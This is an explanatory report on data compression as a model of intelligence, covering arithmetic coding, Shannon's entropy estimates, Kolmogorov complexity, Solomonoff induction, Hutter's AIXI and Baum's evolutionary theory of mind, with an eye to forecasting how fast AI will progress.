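# Data compression as a model of intelligence, and what it implies about the speed of AI progress

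## How prediction, compression and short programs are connected

Lossless data compression encodes data in fewer bits so that a program can recover the original exactly. Several theorists think it is also a good model of intelligence because, in their view, understanding something is largely a matter of finding a short description of it. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has built a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence around this idea, the computer scientist Eric Baum has applied it to the human mind, and the physicist Max Tegmark has pursued it in physics and in neural networks. Large language models made the idea more relevant in practice, because the number their developers try to reduce in training is, up to a change of units, the size of a compressed file. Since anyone can track that number over the years, some people have tried to use it to predict how fast AI will pass human ability.

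The link between compression and intelligence runs through prediction, and a small example is enough to work it out by hand.

### What a prediction costs in bits

Suppose a sender wants to transmit text as zeros and ones, using as few bits as possible. If the sender assigns the code "0" to some symbol, no other code may begin with 0, or the receiver could not tell where one code ends and the next begins. A one-bit code therefore uses up half of the available codes, a two-bit code a quarter, and a code of *n* bits a share of 2<sup>−n</sup>. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, a rule known as Kraft's inequality. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this rule. The sender uses the fewest bits on average when each symbol's share equals its probability. A symbol with probability *p* then takes −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) bits, which is one bit at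 a probability of 1/2, three bits at 1/8, and about ten at 1/1,000.

A symbol with a probability of 0.9 should ideally take 0.15 bits, but a separate code for each symbol can't be shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, gets around this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the full interval and divides it into slices, one per possible symbol, each with a width proportional to the symbol's predicted probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurs, gets new probabilities from the predictor, and divides that slice the same way.

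The word THE followed by a space is four symbols long, in an alphabet of 27 symbols with the space sorted before A. A good predictor of English might give the first symbol, T, a probability of 1/8 and each of the next three a probability of 1/2. A predictor with no information about English gives every symbol a probability of 1/27.

| Symbol | Good predictor's probability | Cost in bits | Interval kept, in 64ths | Bad predictor's cost in bits |
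|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1/8 | 3 | 48 to 56 | 4.75 |
| H | 1/2 | 1 | 50 to 54 | 4.75 |
| E | 1/2 | 1 | 51 to 53 | 4.75 |
| space | 1/2 | 1 | 51 to 52 | 4.75 |
| Total | 1/64 | 6 | | 19.02 |

The intervals assume that the symbols sorted before T have a combined probability of 3/4, that H and then E each take the middle half of the remaining interval, and that the space takes the lower half. The final interval starts at 51/64, which is 0.110011 in binary, and contains every binary fraction beginning with those six digits, so the compressed message is 110011. With the bad predictor, the same four symbols need about 19 bits. A confidently wrong predictor does even worse on the letters it gets wrong. If it gave H a 1 in 1,000 chance after T, that letter alone would need about ten bits.

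To decode the message, the receiver runs the same predictor. The number 51/64 falls in the slice for T, so the first letter is T. The receiver feeds T to the predictor, divides the slice as the sender did, finds that the next letter is H, and repeats the process for the remaining letters. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put the overhead at about one bit for an entire message, plus a negligible amount for rounding. Both sides must compute identical probabilities. Matt Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, explains that people predict text well but cannot compress it because no two people would agree exactly on the probability of every string, and one person's estimates change from day to day.

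Any compressor can also be used as a predictor. One can append each possible next letter to a text and measure how much longer the compressed file becomes. If adding E after TH lengthens the file by one bit, the compressor has in effect given E a probability of 1/2; if adding Q lengthens it by ten bits, Q's probability is about 1 in 1,000. Delétang and colleagues used this method to turn gzip, a common file compressor, into a crude generator. Whether or not its programmer had probabilities in mind, any lossless compressor ["implicitly defines a probabilistic model"], in the words of *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026).

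A model used for compression always favors some kinds of data over others. There are 256 times as many possible files of a given length as files one byte shorter, so no compressor can shorten more than about 0.4% of the files of that length by even one byte. Compression works on real text because real text is far from random.

### Entropy, loss, perplexity and bits per character

The entropy of a source of text is the average number of bits per symbol needed to encode the text using a predictor that knows the true probabilities. No lossless code can use fewer bits on average. Real predictors don't know the true probabilities, so they need more bits, and the average number they need is called the loss, or cross-entropy. Pretraining adjusts a language model's internal numbers to lower this loss on a large body of text. Delétang and colleagues point out that this makes pretraining a search for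 maximum compression, even if no one writes out a compressed file.

Loss is reported in several units. Training software usually takes natural logarithms, which gives the loss in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. The bad predictor above has a perplexity of 27, while a model with a loss of 1 nat has a perplexity of 2.72. Equal drops in loss therefore reduce perplexity by equal proportions, so a drop of 0.1 nats always cuts it by about 10%.

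Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than letters, and each family of models splits text differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them in a given text, so *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the total number of bits by the number of characters before comparing models. If tokens average 4.8 characters, a loss of 1 nat per token is 1.44 bits per token, or 0.30 bits per character. Bits per byte is nearly the same measure for English, since most English characters take up one byte.

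### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used a person's guesses to study how predictable English is. He already had figures from letter counts. A letter takes 4.70 bits if all letters are equally likely, 4.14 if you know how common each letter is, and about 3.3 if you use tables of three-letter groups. But the tables could not capture grammar, idiom or sense, which a native speaker knows. Shannon therefore had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, learning the right answer after each guess. In one passage the subject got 89 of 129 symbols right the first time. Most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

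Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash and observed that the result still held all the information in the original. Anyone with an exact mathematical twin of the subject could recover every letter from the reduced text, because the twin would make the same guesses. Arithmetic coding similarly relies on the encoder and decoder sharing the same predictor.

To estimate entropy from the guessing game, Shannon had the subject keep guessing until they got the right letter, and recorded the number of guesses. This turns the text into a sequence of guess counts, mostly 1s. The entropy of those counts is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and a related formula gives a lower bound. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

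These figures are still the usual benchmark for human-level prediction, although they come from a single subject. According to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), that subject was Shannon's wife. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, they repeated the game online with 683 people and collected 172,954 predictions. They estimated 1.22 bits per character by extrapolating to unlimited context; the lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41. They could not stop participants from looking the sentences up. Shannon's alphabet also had no capitals or punctuation, which Mahoney estimates add about a quarter of a bit per character.

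Language models now play the same game. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that four of them fell within Shannon's bounds when given 100 characters of context. Shannon thought the number of bits needed per character might level off at around 100 letters of context, but on web text it kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, it did seem to level off. Nobody knows how far English can be compressed.

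### Short programs

Probabilities are not the only way to describe a pattern. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares strings of 10,000 bits that begin like this:

- 00010001000100010001…
- 01110100110100100110…

The upper string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, so the one-line program "print 0001, 2,500 times" outputs it. The lower string came from coin tosses. Almost certainly, no program that outputs it is much shorter than the string, because it has no pattern that a program could use to shorten it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data is.

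A short program can capture patterns that simple statistics miss. The digits of π look random, and a predictor that only counted digit frequencies would need 3.32 bits for each digit, however many it had seen. Someone who recognises π can replace a million digits with a short program and predict the next digit with certainty. The example comes from the FAQ of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a competition to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Solomonoff induction generalises this by predicting with every program that fits the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight.

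No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Mahoney gives a short proof. If such a program existed, another program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity was at least 10,000 bits. The searching program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, yet it would output a string that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can output. People can keep finding better compressions, but they never know whether they have reached the best.

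### Why the size of the model counts

The practical substitute, minimum description length, picks from a limited set of models the one that minimizes the size of the model plus the size of the data encoded with it. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to record. A curve that wiggles through every point leaves no errors, but its many coefficients take more bits, and it tends to predict new points badly. The total is usually smallest for a curve between these two.

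If the size of the model isn't counted, compression is trivial, because a "decompressor" that contains a copy of the file can restore it from an empty input. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size with Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 32.3% for gzip. But when they added the model's parameters, the total was 1,409% of the original. The parameters take up a fixed amount of space, so they matter less as the amount of data grows. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, estimated that the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with its parameters included, would need about 2.9 gigabytes of news text to beat a conventional compressor.

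Another method, prequential coding, avoids sending the parameters at all. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of text with it, both sides train on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and so on. The total code length is the sum of the network's losses on each new batch, so a model that learns quickly gets a short code however many parameters it has. Yang and colleagues measure a model's complexity by how much longer this code is than the finished model's code for the same data. On two sets of images, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. Researchers still dispute whether simplicity explains why very large networks perform well on new data.

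AI developers mostly measure loss on held-out data instead, meaning text kept out of training. This guards against memorized answers only if the text is new to the model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's original LLaMA on Wikipedia and BBC articles month by month. The model's compression worsened quickly on text written after 2020, around when its training data ended.

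### Takeoff, and three claims about compression

The forecasts that draw on compression are mostly about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. One way a takeoff could happen is through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker. *Rapid AI Takeover* credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

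People use "slow" and "fast" takeoff in different ways, which causes confusion. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. A takeoff can be slow in that sense and still arrive early, because the gradual growth may have started sooner. For this reason, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In this report, "slow" and "fast" refer to how long the takeoff lasts, not when it begins.

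Writers often conflate three claims about compression: that good compression requires intelligence, that it is enough for intelligence, and that progress in compression measures progress in intelligence. The implications for takeoff depend on which claim a writer is making.

The argument that compression needs intelligence rests on examples. Mahoney observed in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) that predicting the word after "Roses are" takes some of the knowledge needed to answer a question about roses. The Hutter Prize's FAQ presents an encyclopedia article with twelve words deleted and shows that restoring them takes grammar, some counting and knowledge of markup languages. These examples are convincing for the last gains in compression but much less so for the first, because gzip, which nobody thinks understands text, removes two-thirds of a Wikipedia file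 by spotting repeated strings.

Mahoney argues in the benchmark's rationale that predicting text well enough is sufficient for AI. If a machine knew the exact probability of every string people might write, it could compute the probability of each answer to any question and reply just as a person would. A judge in Turing's imitation game could not tell the two apart. The argument requires perfect, or at least very good, probabilities, and it shows only that the machine would answer as people do, mistakes included, not that it would answer better. Predicting is also not the same as acting. The Hutter Prize's FAQ states that "Lossless compression implies AI", but it also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and names utility maximization, choosing actions for their results, as a key ingredient alongside compression.

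One could accept all of this and still doubt that compression is a good measure of intelligence. The prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, describes reducing intelligence to "hard file size numbers", and Huang and colleagues tested the idea by comparing models' compression with their benchmark scores. But loss is an average over everything in the text, so an important new skill may barely change it. Suppose a model learns to do long multiplication, and one character in 10,000 depends on that skill. If the model saves three bits each time, its average loss falls by 0.0003 bits per character, less than it might fall from slightly better guesses about commas. A steady decline in loss could therefore accompany either steady or sudden gains in ability, and this difference matters for takeoff forecasts.

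## Solomonoff and Hutter: intelligence as ideal prediction, 1964 to 2007

Restoring deleted words in an encyclopedia seems to take intelligence, but this example doesn't define intelligence or show how much more of it a better compressor has. Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter tried to make the idea exact. In 1964 Solomonoff, an American mathematician, described an ideal predictor that weighs programs by their length. From 2000 Hutter built an ideal agent around that predictor, and in 2007 he and his colleague Shane Legg used the same mathematics to define a score for intelligence. The theory of prediction has held up well, but the theory of action has turned out to be much weaker, partly because of theorems that Hutter helped to prove.

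### Weighing programs by their length

Solomonoff defined the prior probability of a string as the chance that a computer program prints something beginning with that string when each bit of the program is chosen by a coin toss. A given program of length *l* comes up with probability 2<sup>−l</sup>. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) presents this prior as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation, and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits.

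A toy version needs only three programs, with made-up lengths, and the sequence 0101010.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share after 0 | Share after 010101 | Share after 0101010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1% | 6% | 0% |

All three programs output 0 first. For the second bit, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 79%, because the shortest program predicts 0 and has most of the weight. The bit is 1, which eliminates that program. The other two agree until the seventh bit, where the mixture gives 0 a probability of 94%. That bit is 0, which leaves only "repeat 01 forever".

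With these predictions, encoding the sequence takes 2.25 bits for the second bit, 0.09 bits for the seventh and none afterwards, or 2.34 bits in total. A mixture of every possible program would need more, but never more than 10 bits, however long the sequence ran. It would always give the sequence at least the weight of the 10-bit program that prints it, and a string with a probability of 2<sup>−10</sup> takes 10 bits to encode.

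Predicting random sources works in much the same way, except that the programs compute probabilities instead of definite symbols. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The predictor can't predict each toss with certainty, but it learns to give heads a probability of 60%.

### The bound on total error

Solomonoff proved the general result in 1978. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and square it. Add up these squares over an endless sequence. If K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source μ, the expected total is at most

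½ ln 2 · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ),

give or take a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 350. On average, then, the predictor's probabilities can be off by 0.5 or more on no more than about 1,400 occasions, ever.

Hutter later derived a bound on the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the same 1,000-bit source is partly random, so that even someone who knows it perfectly guesses a tenth of the bits wrong. Over a million bits, that person makes 100,000 mistakes, and Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 18,000 more. Over 100 million bits, the predictor makes at most 1.7% more mistakes than that person.

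Solomonoff's bound assumes only that some program can compute the source's probabilities, whereas most guarantees in statistics hold only if the truth belongs to a family of models that the statistician picked beforehand, such as straight lines. The bound also links learning to compression, since the shorter the description of a source, the fewer errors the predictor makes before it has learned the source. Hutter considers sequence prediction solved, apart from the computing time it requires.

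The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. In the toy example, almost all the learning happened at the second bit. With different programs, it could have spread over thousands of bits. So even for an ideal predictor, the theorem does not determine whether improvement is gradual or sudden.

### AIXI: adding actions and rewards

A predictor watches a sequence it cannot influence, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. In Hutter's framework, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation,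 and the dollar is the reward.

AIXI picks each action as follows:

1. It keeps every program that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken. Each of these programs is a possible environment.
2. It gives a program of length *l* the weight 2<sup>−l</sup>, as Solomonoff's predictor does.
3. For every possible policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do in any situation, it works out the total reward in each of these environments and averages the totals using the weights.
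4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest average, receives a new observation and reward, and starts again.

In symbols, AIXI looks for the policy *p* that maximizes

Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> · V(p, q),

where *q* runs over the remaining environments, ℓ(q) is the length of *q*, and V(p, q) is the total reward that *p* collects in *q* up to the horizon.

The coin game shows how the weights affect the choice when only two environments are possible: fair coins, and trick coins that always land heads. If the trick coins take three more bits to describe, the weights start at 8 to 1 in favor of fair coins. Guessing one head then wins an average of 8/9 × 1/2 = $0.44, and guessing two heads wins 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = $0.33, so the agent guesses one. If both coins land heads, the weights shift to 2 to 1, because fair coins do that a quarter of the time and trick coins always do.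 Guessing one head now wins an average of $0.33 and guessing two wins $0.50, so the agent switches to two.

This game needs no planning, because guesses don't affect the coins. Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide does require planning. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every time step. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next time step earns far more than resting. An agent that looks only one time step ahead stays at the bottom, while AIXI compares whole sequences of actions and climbs.

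Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he could not prove this in any strong sense. He listed AIXI's "universal optimality" as something he expected to be true.

### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

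Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The score Υ (upsilon) is the weighted sum of these expected rewards.

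The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight because intelligence tests already favor simplicity implicitly. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on a test. A complex environment can still be easy, though, if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

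Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it excels in only one environment, and if the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, that environment has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>. A crude program that keeps a table of which action brought a reward after each observation scores higher, because the table helps a little in a great many environments. AIXI is constructed to have the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, and suggested that humans might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

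### From the theory to file sizes

Hutter's case for compression starts from the premise that an agent must predict the results of its actions to act well. Solomonoff's theorem shows that it can predict well by finding short programs that reproduce its experience so far. A short program that reproduces some data is a compressed copy of it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter compared the Kolmogorov complexity of a file to the size of the smallest possible self-extracting archive, a compressed file that unpacks itself without other software. Making the archive smaller requires finding more regularities in the data, which is hard. Hutter also said on the podcast that he saw no difference "between compression, understanding and prediction".

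Arthur Franz's *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) argues that because AIXI solves general AI in theory, the main task left is to make compression practical. Franz proposed measuring progress in AI by how close an algorithm comes to the best compression of each string that programs up to a certain length can generate. Once the algorithm handles nearly all of these strings, researchers would raise the maximum program length.

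The argument gives good reasons to think that an intelligent agent needs something like compression. It does not show that compression is enough, because AIXI has other parts that a compressor lacks.

Ideal prediction does not supply a goal. AIXI's rewards come from outside, and the same predictor can be used with any goal or none. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a variant of AIXI that always chooses the action with the lowest expected reward. It predicts with the same mixture of programs as AIXI, yet it has the lowest possible intelligence score.

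Another is planning. The rules of chess fit in a very short program, and anyone who knows them can predict exactly what position follows from any move. But that person may still play badly, because playing well also requires searching through a huge number of possible games. Hutter notes that this search would be trivial with unlimited computing power, but his theory measures only how much experience an agent needs, and ignores how long it must think.

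Hutter deliberately separated the information needed to solve a problem from the computing time needed to solve it, and his example is code-breaking. In the RSA encryption system, the public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, so anyone who has the key already has all the information needed to read the messages. Decryption is therefore easy for AIXI, which has no limit on computing time, but a real computer might need an impractical amount of time to find the primes. Leaving out computing time is a large omission for anyone who wants to forecast the speed of AI progress.

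### A predictor is not yet an agent

One could reply that the missing parts are minor. When the environment is known, choosing the best action is standard decision theory, and Hutter himself calls that half of his model unremarkable. On this view, the real problem is that the environment is unknown, and Solomonoff's mixture deals with that.

But the guarantees for prediction do not carry over to action. Suppose that only one of about a million possible actions earns a reward, and always the same one. This environment takes about 20 bits to describe. A predictor that is shown the correct answer after its first attempt makes no further errors, but an agent that is told only whether each action was right may have to try nearly all of the million. In general, a predictor's errors grow in proportion to the complexity K of the source, while an agent's can grow like 2<sup>K</sup>.

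An agent can also make mistakes that it cannot undo. In another of Hutter's examples, the first action leads to either full reward forever or no reward forever, and the agent cannot know which action leads to which. Whatever it chooses, there is an environment in which that choice leaves it with no reward.

Hutter answers that no agent without inside information could do better, so these cases don't count against AIXI. He also showed that if some single agent can eventually reach the best average reward in every environment of a class, an agent built like AIXI for that class can too. This is a fair defense of AIXI, but it doesn't support the analogy with compression. A predictor can learn any computable source from the data it receives, whereas an agent has to decide which data to collect, and collecting them may be slow or dangerous. In the interview, Hutter similarly said that designing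 experiments belongs to decision making, while understanding the resulting data is compression.

Legg and Hutter had doubts about compression tests, because it wasn't clear to them whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They observed that a young child knows a lot about how to get things done in the world, but that little of this knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia. They also had doubts about the C-Test, developed by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, which asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j and grades the sequences by complexity. Legg and Hutter praised it as the only formal definition of intelligence that had yet produced a usable test. But they wrote that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator", and the C-Test measures only prediction.

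### The choice of machine

Kolmogorov complexity barely depends on the choice of programming language or machine, because a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. Switching machines likewise changes the number of prediction errors in Solomonoff induction by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence, one can always choose a machine that predicts any desired continuation. The choice of machine matters less as the sequence gets longer, and putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the sequence can speed this up.

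Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, they build a machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure. On this machine AIXI follows the policy, because any departure seems likely to end all future reward. While AIXI follows it, this world looks exactly like a normal one, so AIXI never gets evidence that the penalty isn't real. It departs from the policy only if the reward it expects from following it falls below some threshold, which the machine's designer can set as low as they like.

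If the policy correctly guesses every third bit of a sequence and misses the rest, AIXI ends up earning a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half. By one measure, the machine doesn't have to be very unusual. If the threshold is 1% of the maximum reward, programs for an ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on it.

This also undermines the intelligence score. Depending on the machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and almost any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for simple machines and highly capable agents. In 2015 Leike and Hutter called the score "entirely subjective".

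Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. One could require a machine that some standard machine can imitate with a short translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

A more promising reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Eventually the agent disobeys and discovers that nothing terrible happens. But exploring can do harm if some of the threats are real. One exploring agent approaches the best possible average reward whichever machine is used, but according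 to Leike and Hutter it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The preference for simplicity is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Hutter defends the razor on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says that if the world follows simple rules, one can prove that Occam's razor is the best method in a certain sense, and he argues that physics gives us good evidence of such rules. He admits that using Occam's razor to conclude that the universe is simple is "a little bit self referential".

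These problems weaken the theory of prediction only slightly. A better compressor has found more structure in its data, and the choice of machine matters little to that comparison when there is enough data. But there is no equally objective way to measure how much more intelligent the better compressor is.

### Uncomputable definitions and practical approximations

No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter defend uncomputable definitions by comparing intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has no regularities at all, and no finite set of tests can confirm that. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore argue for keeping the strong definition and looking for better tests.

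That is a good defense of a definition, but Hutter also claims that his theory reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions". To show that the reduction has some substance, he designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length *l* that take at most time *t* per step. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. At each step it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any other program within the same limits.

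AIXItl needs a computing time of about t · 2<sup>l</sup> per step. Even if programs were limited to 100 bits, it might have to run up to about 10<sup>30</sup> of them at every step, after an even longer initial search for proofs. So AIXItl shows that a computable answer exists, but it does not solve the hard part of building AI.

A milder way to account for computing time is to count it as part of complexity. Leonid Levin's version adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that takes a million steps counts as about 20 bits longer. Levin's measure is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter suggested using it in a practical intelligence test that would generate random programs, treat each one as an environment, and average an agent's results. Legg and Veness worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*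 (2011).

Researchers have also built small approximations of AIXI. Franz describes one from 2011 by Joel Veness, Hutter and others. It replaces the set of all programs with models that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, and it estimates the value of actions by random sampling. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker, several mazes and a version of Pac-Man without task-specific code. Franz considered this an impressive step towards generality but doubted that the method could go much further, because the number of possible patterns grows too quickly as the relevant history gets longer.

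Hutter himself raised a deeper worry about computing time. Evolution has in effect carried out an enormous computation, and human genes may store some of the results, which guide our reasoning. A short general algorithm might take far too long to rediscover them. In that case, intelligence could be complicated after all, and Hutter's formula would leave out the important part.

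## Baum: the mind as a compact program found by evolution, 2004

Hutter worried that evolution might have done much of the work of making people intelligent, and that his formula would leave that work out. Eric Baum, a physicist who had moved into computer science at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, built a theory of mind around evolution's role. In *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) argued that the mind is a compact program, that this program is in our DNA rather than in the brain, and that evolution did most of the computing needed to find it.

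### A small genome and a lot of experience

The argument begins with the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each takes 2 bits, because there are four possibilities, so the genome fits in 750 megabytes. According to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, Baum thought the effective content was around 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. That is a hundredth of the size of the Wikipedia file used for the Hutter Prize.

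Baum then estimated, very roughly, that evolution ran through 10<sup>35</sup> creatures on the way to humans. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, used a figure of 10<sup>44</sup>. The argument holds even with an error that large, because it depends only on the genome being tiny compared with the experience that shaped it.

Ten megabytes is too small to hold a separate response to every situation those creatures met. A program that small can cope with so many situations only by using regularities they share, such as the geometry of space or the way causes lead to effects. In the book, Baum equates this with meaning: "Semantics is equivalent to capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world." On this view, part of a program means something when it corresponds to something in the world and the program uses that correspondence to act.

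Limbs are a good example of what Baum means by compact code. An engineer might specify a leg by describing the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, and the description would be enormous. Genes specify how the bones grow, and the rest develops through a series of searches. Muscle cells attach to whatever bones they find, nerves grow until they find muscles, and blood vessels grow toward cells that lack oxygen. This code is shorter, and it also works when the body changes in new ways, so if a mutation makes a bone longer, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust to fit it.

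Baum thinks that genes encode the mind the same way, as modules reused across many tasks, so solving a new problem often takes only a new combination of existing modules. In the 2008 paper he defines understanding a domain as the ability to quickly produce programs for new problems in it.

### Why a short rule that fits many examples should keep working

Baum's case for compactness draws on about 20 years of research in learning theory. The simplest such result, an Occam bound, takes only a few lines to derive.

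Suppose someone searches through yes-or-no rules that can each be described in *b* bits, and finds one that gets all of *m* examples right. The rule might just have been lucky. But there are at most 2<sup>b</sup> such rules, and a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time gets *m* independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−εm</sup>. The chance that any bad rule passes is therefore below 2<sup>b</sup> · e<sup>−εm</sup>. If we want this chance to be at most δ, we need

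m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, we can be confident at level 1 − δ that a rule that fits them all will have an error rate of at most ε on new examples from the same source.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, an error of at most 1% and a confidence of 99%, *m* is (693.1 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> rules of this length, but each rule with an error above 1% has less than a 1 in 10<sup>305</sup> chance of getting 70,000 examples right, so it is very unlikely that any of them will. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% takes only about 900 more examples, while halving the permitted error doubles the number of examples needed.

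| Rule or program | Size in bits | Examples needed for 1% error at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| A table storing 70,000 yes-or-no answers | 70,000 | 4.9 million |
| The genome's effective content, by Baum's estimate | 80 million | 5.5 billion |
| The whole genome | 6 billion | 416 billion |

The table of stored answers fits its 70,000 examples perfectly, but the bound gives no guarantee that it will get the next example right. A 1,000-bit rule that fits the same examples almost certainly reflects a real pattern in them. If the answers were coin tosses, the chance that any rule of that length would match them all is 2<sup>−69,000</sup>.

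*Occam's Razor* (2016) questions whether we have good reason to prefer simpler theories. The bound largely avoids this objection because it depends on the number of rules considered, not on the truth being simple. If no short rule fits the data, the search fails. Any list of 2<sup>b</sup> rules would get the same guarantee, however strange the rules, as long as someone fixed the list before looking at the data.

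The bound applies only loosely to evolution, so the table supports Baum less strongly than it appears to, even though both genome figures are far below 10<sup>35</sup>. Creatures are not independent examples, since most lived much as their parents did, and surviving is not the same as answering a question correctly. Palermo doubts that evolution resembles a search for a program that reproduces a fixed set of data, and asks whether humans or ants are the fitter organism, given that there are around 10<sup>16</sup> ants. Baum described the book as extrapolating from learning theory, which seems about right. The bound makes it plausible that a compact genome generalizes, but doesn't establish how well.

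### Does compression amount to meaning?

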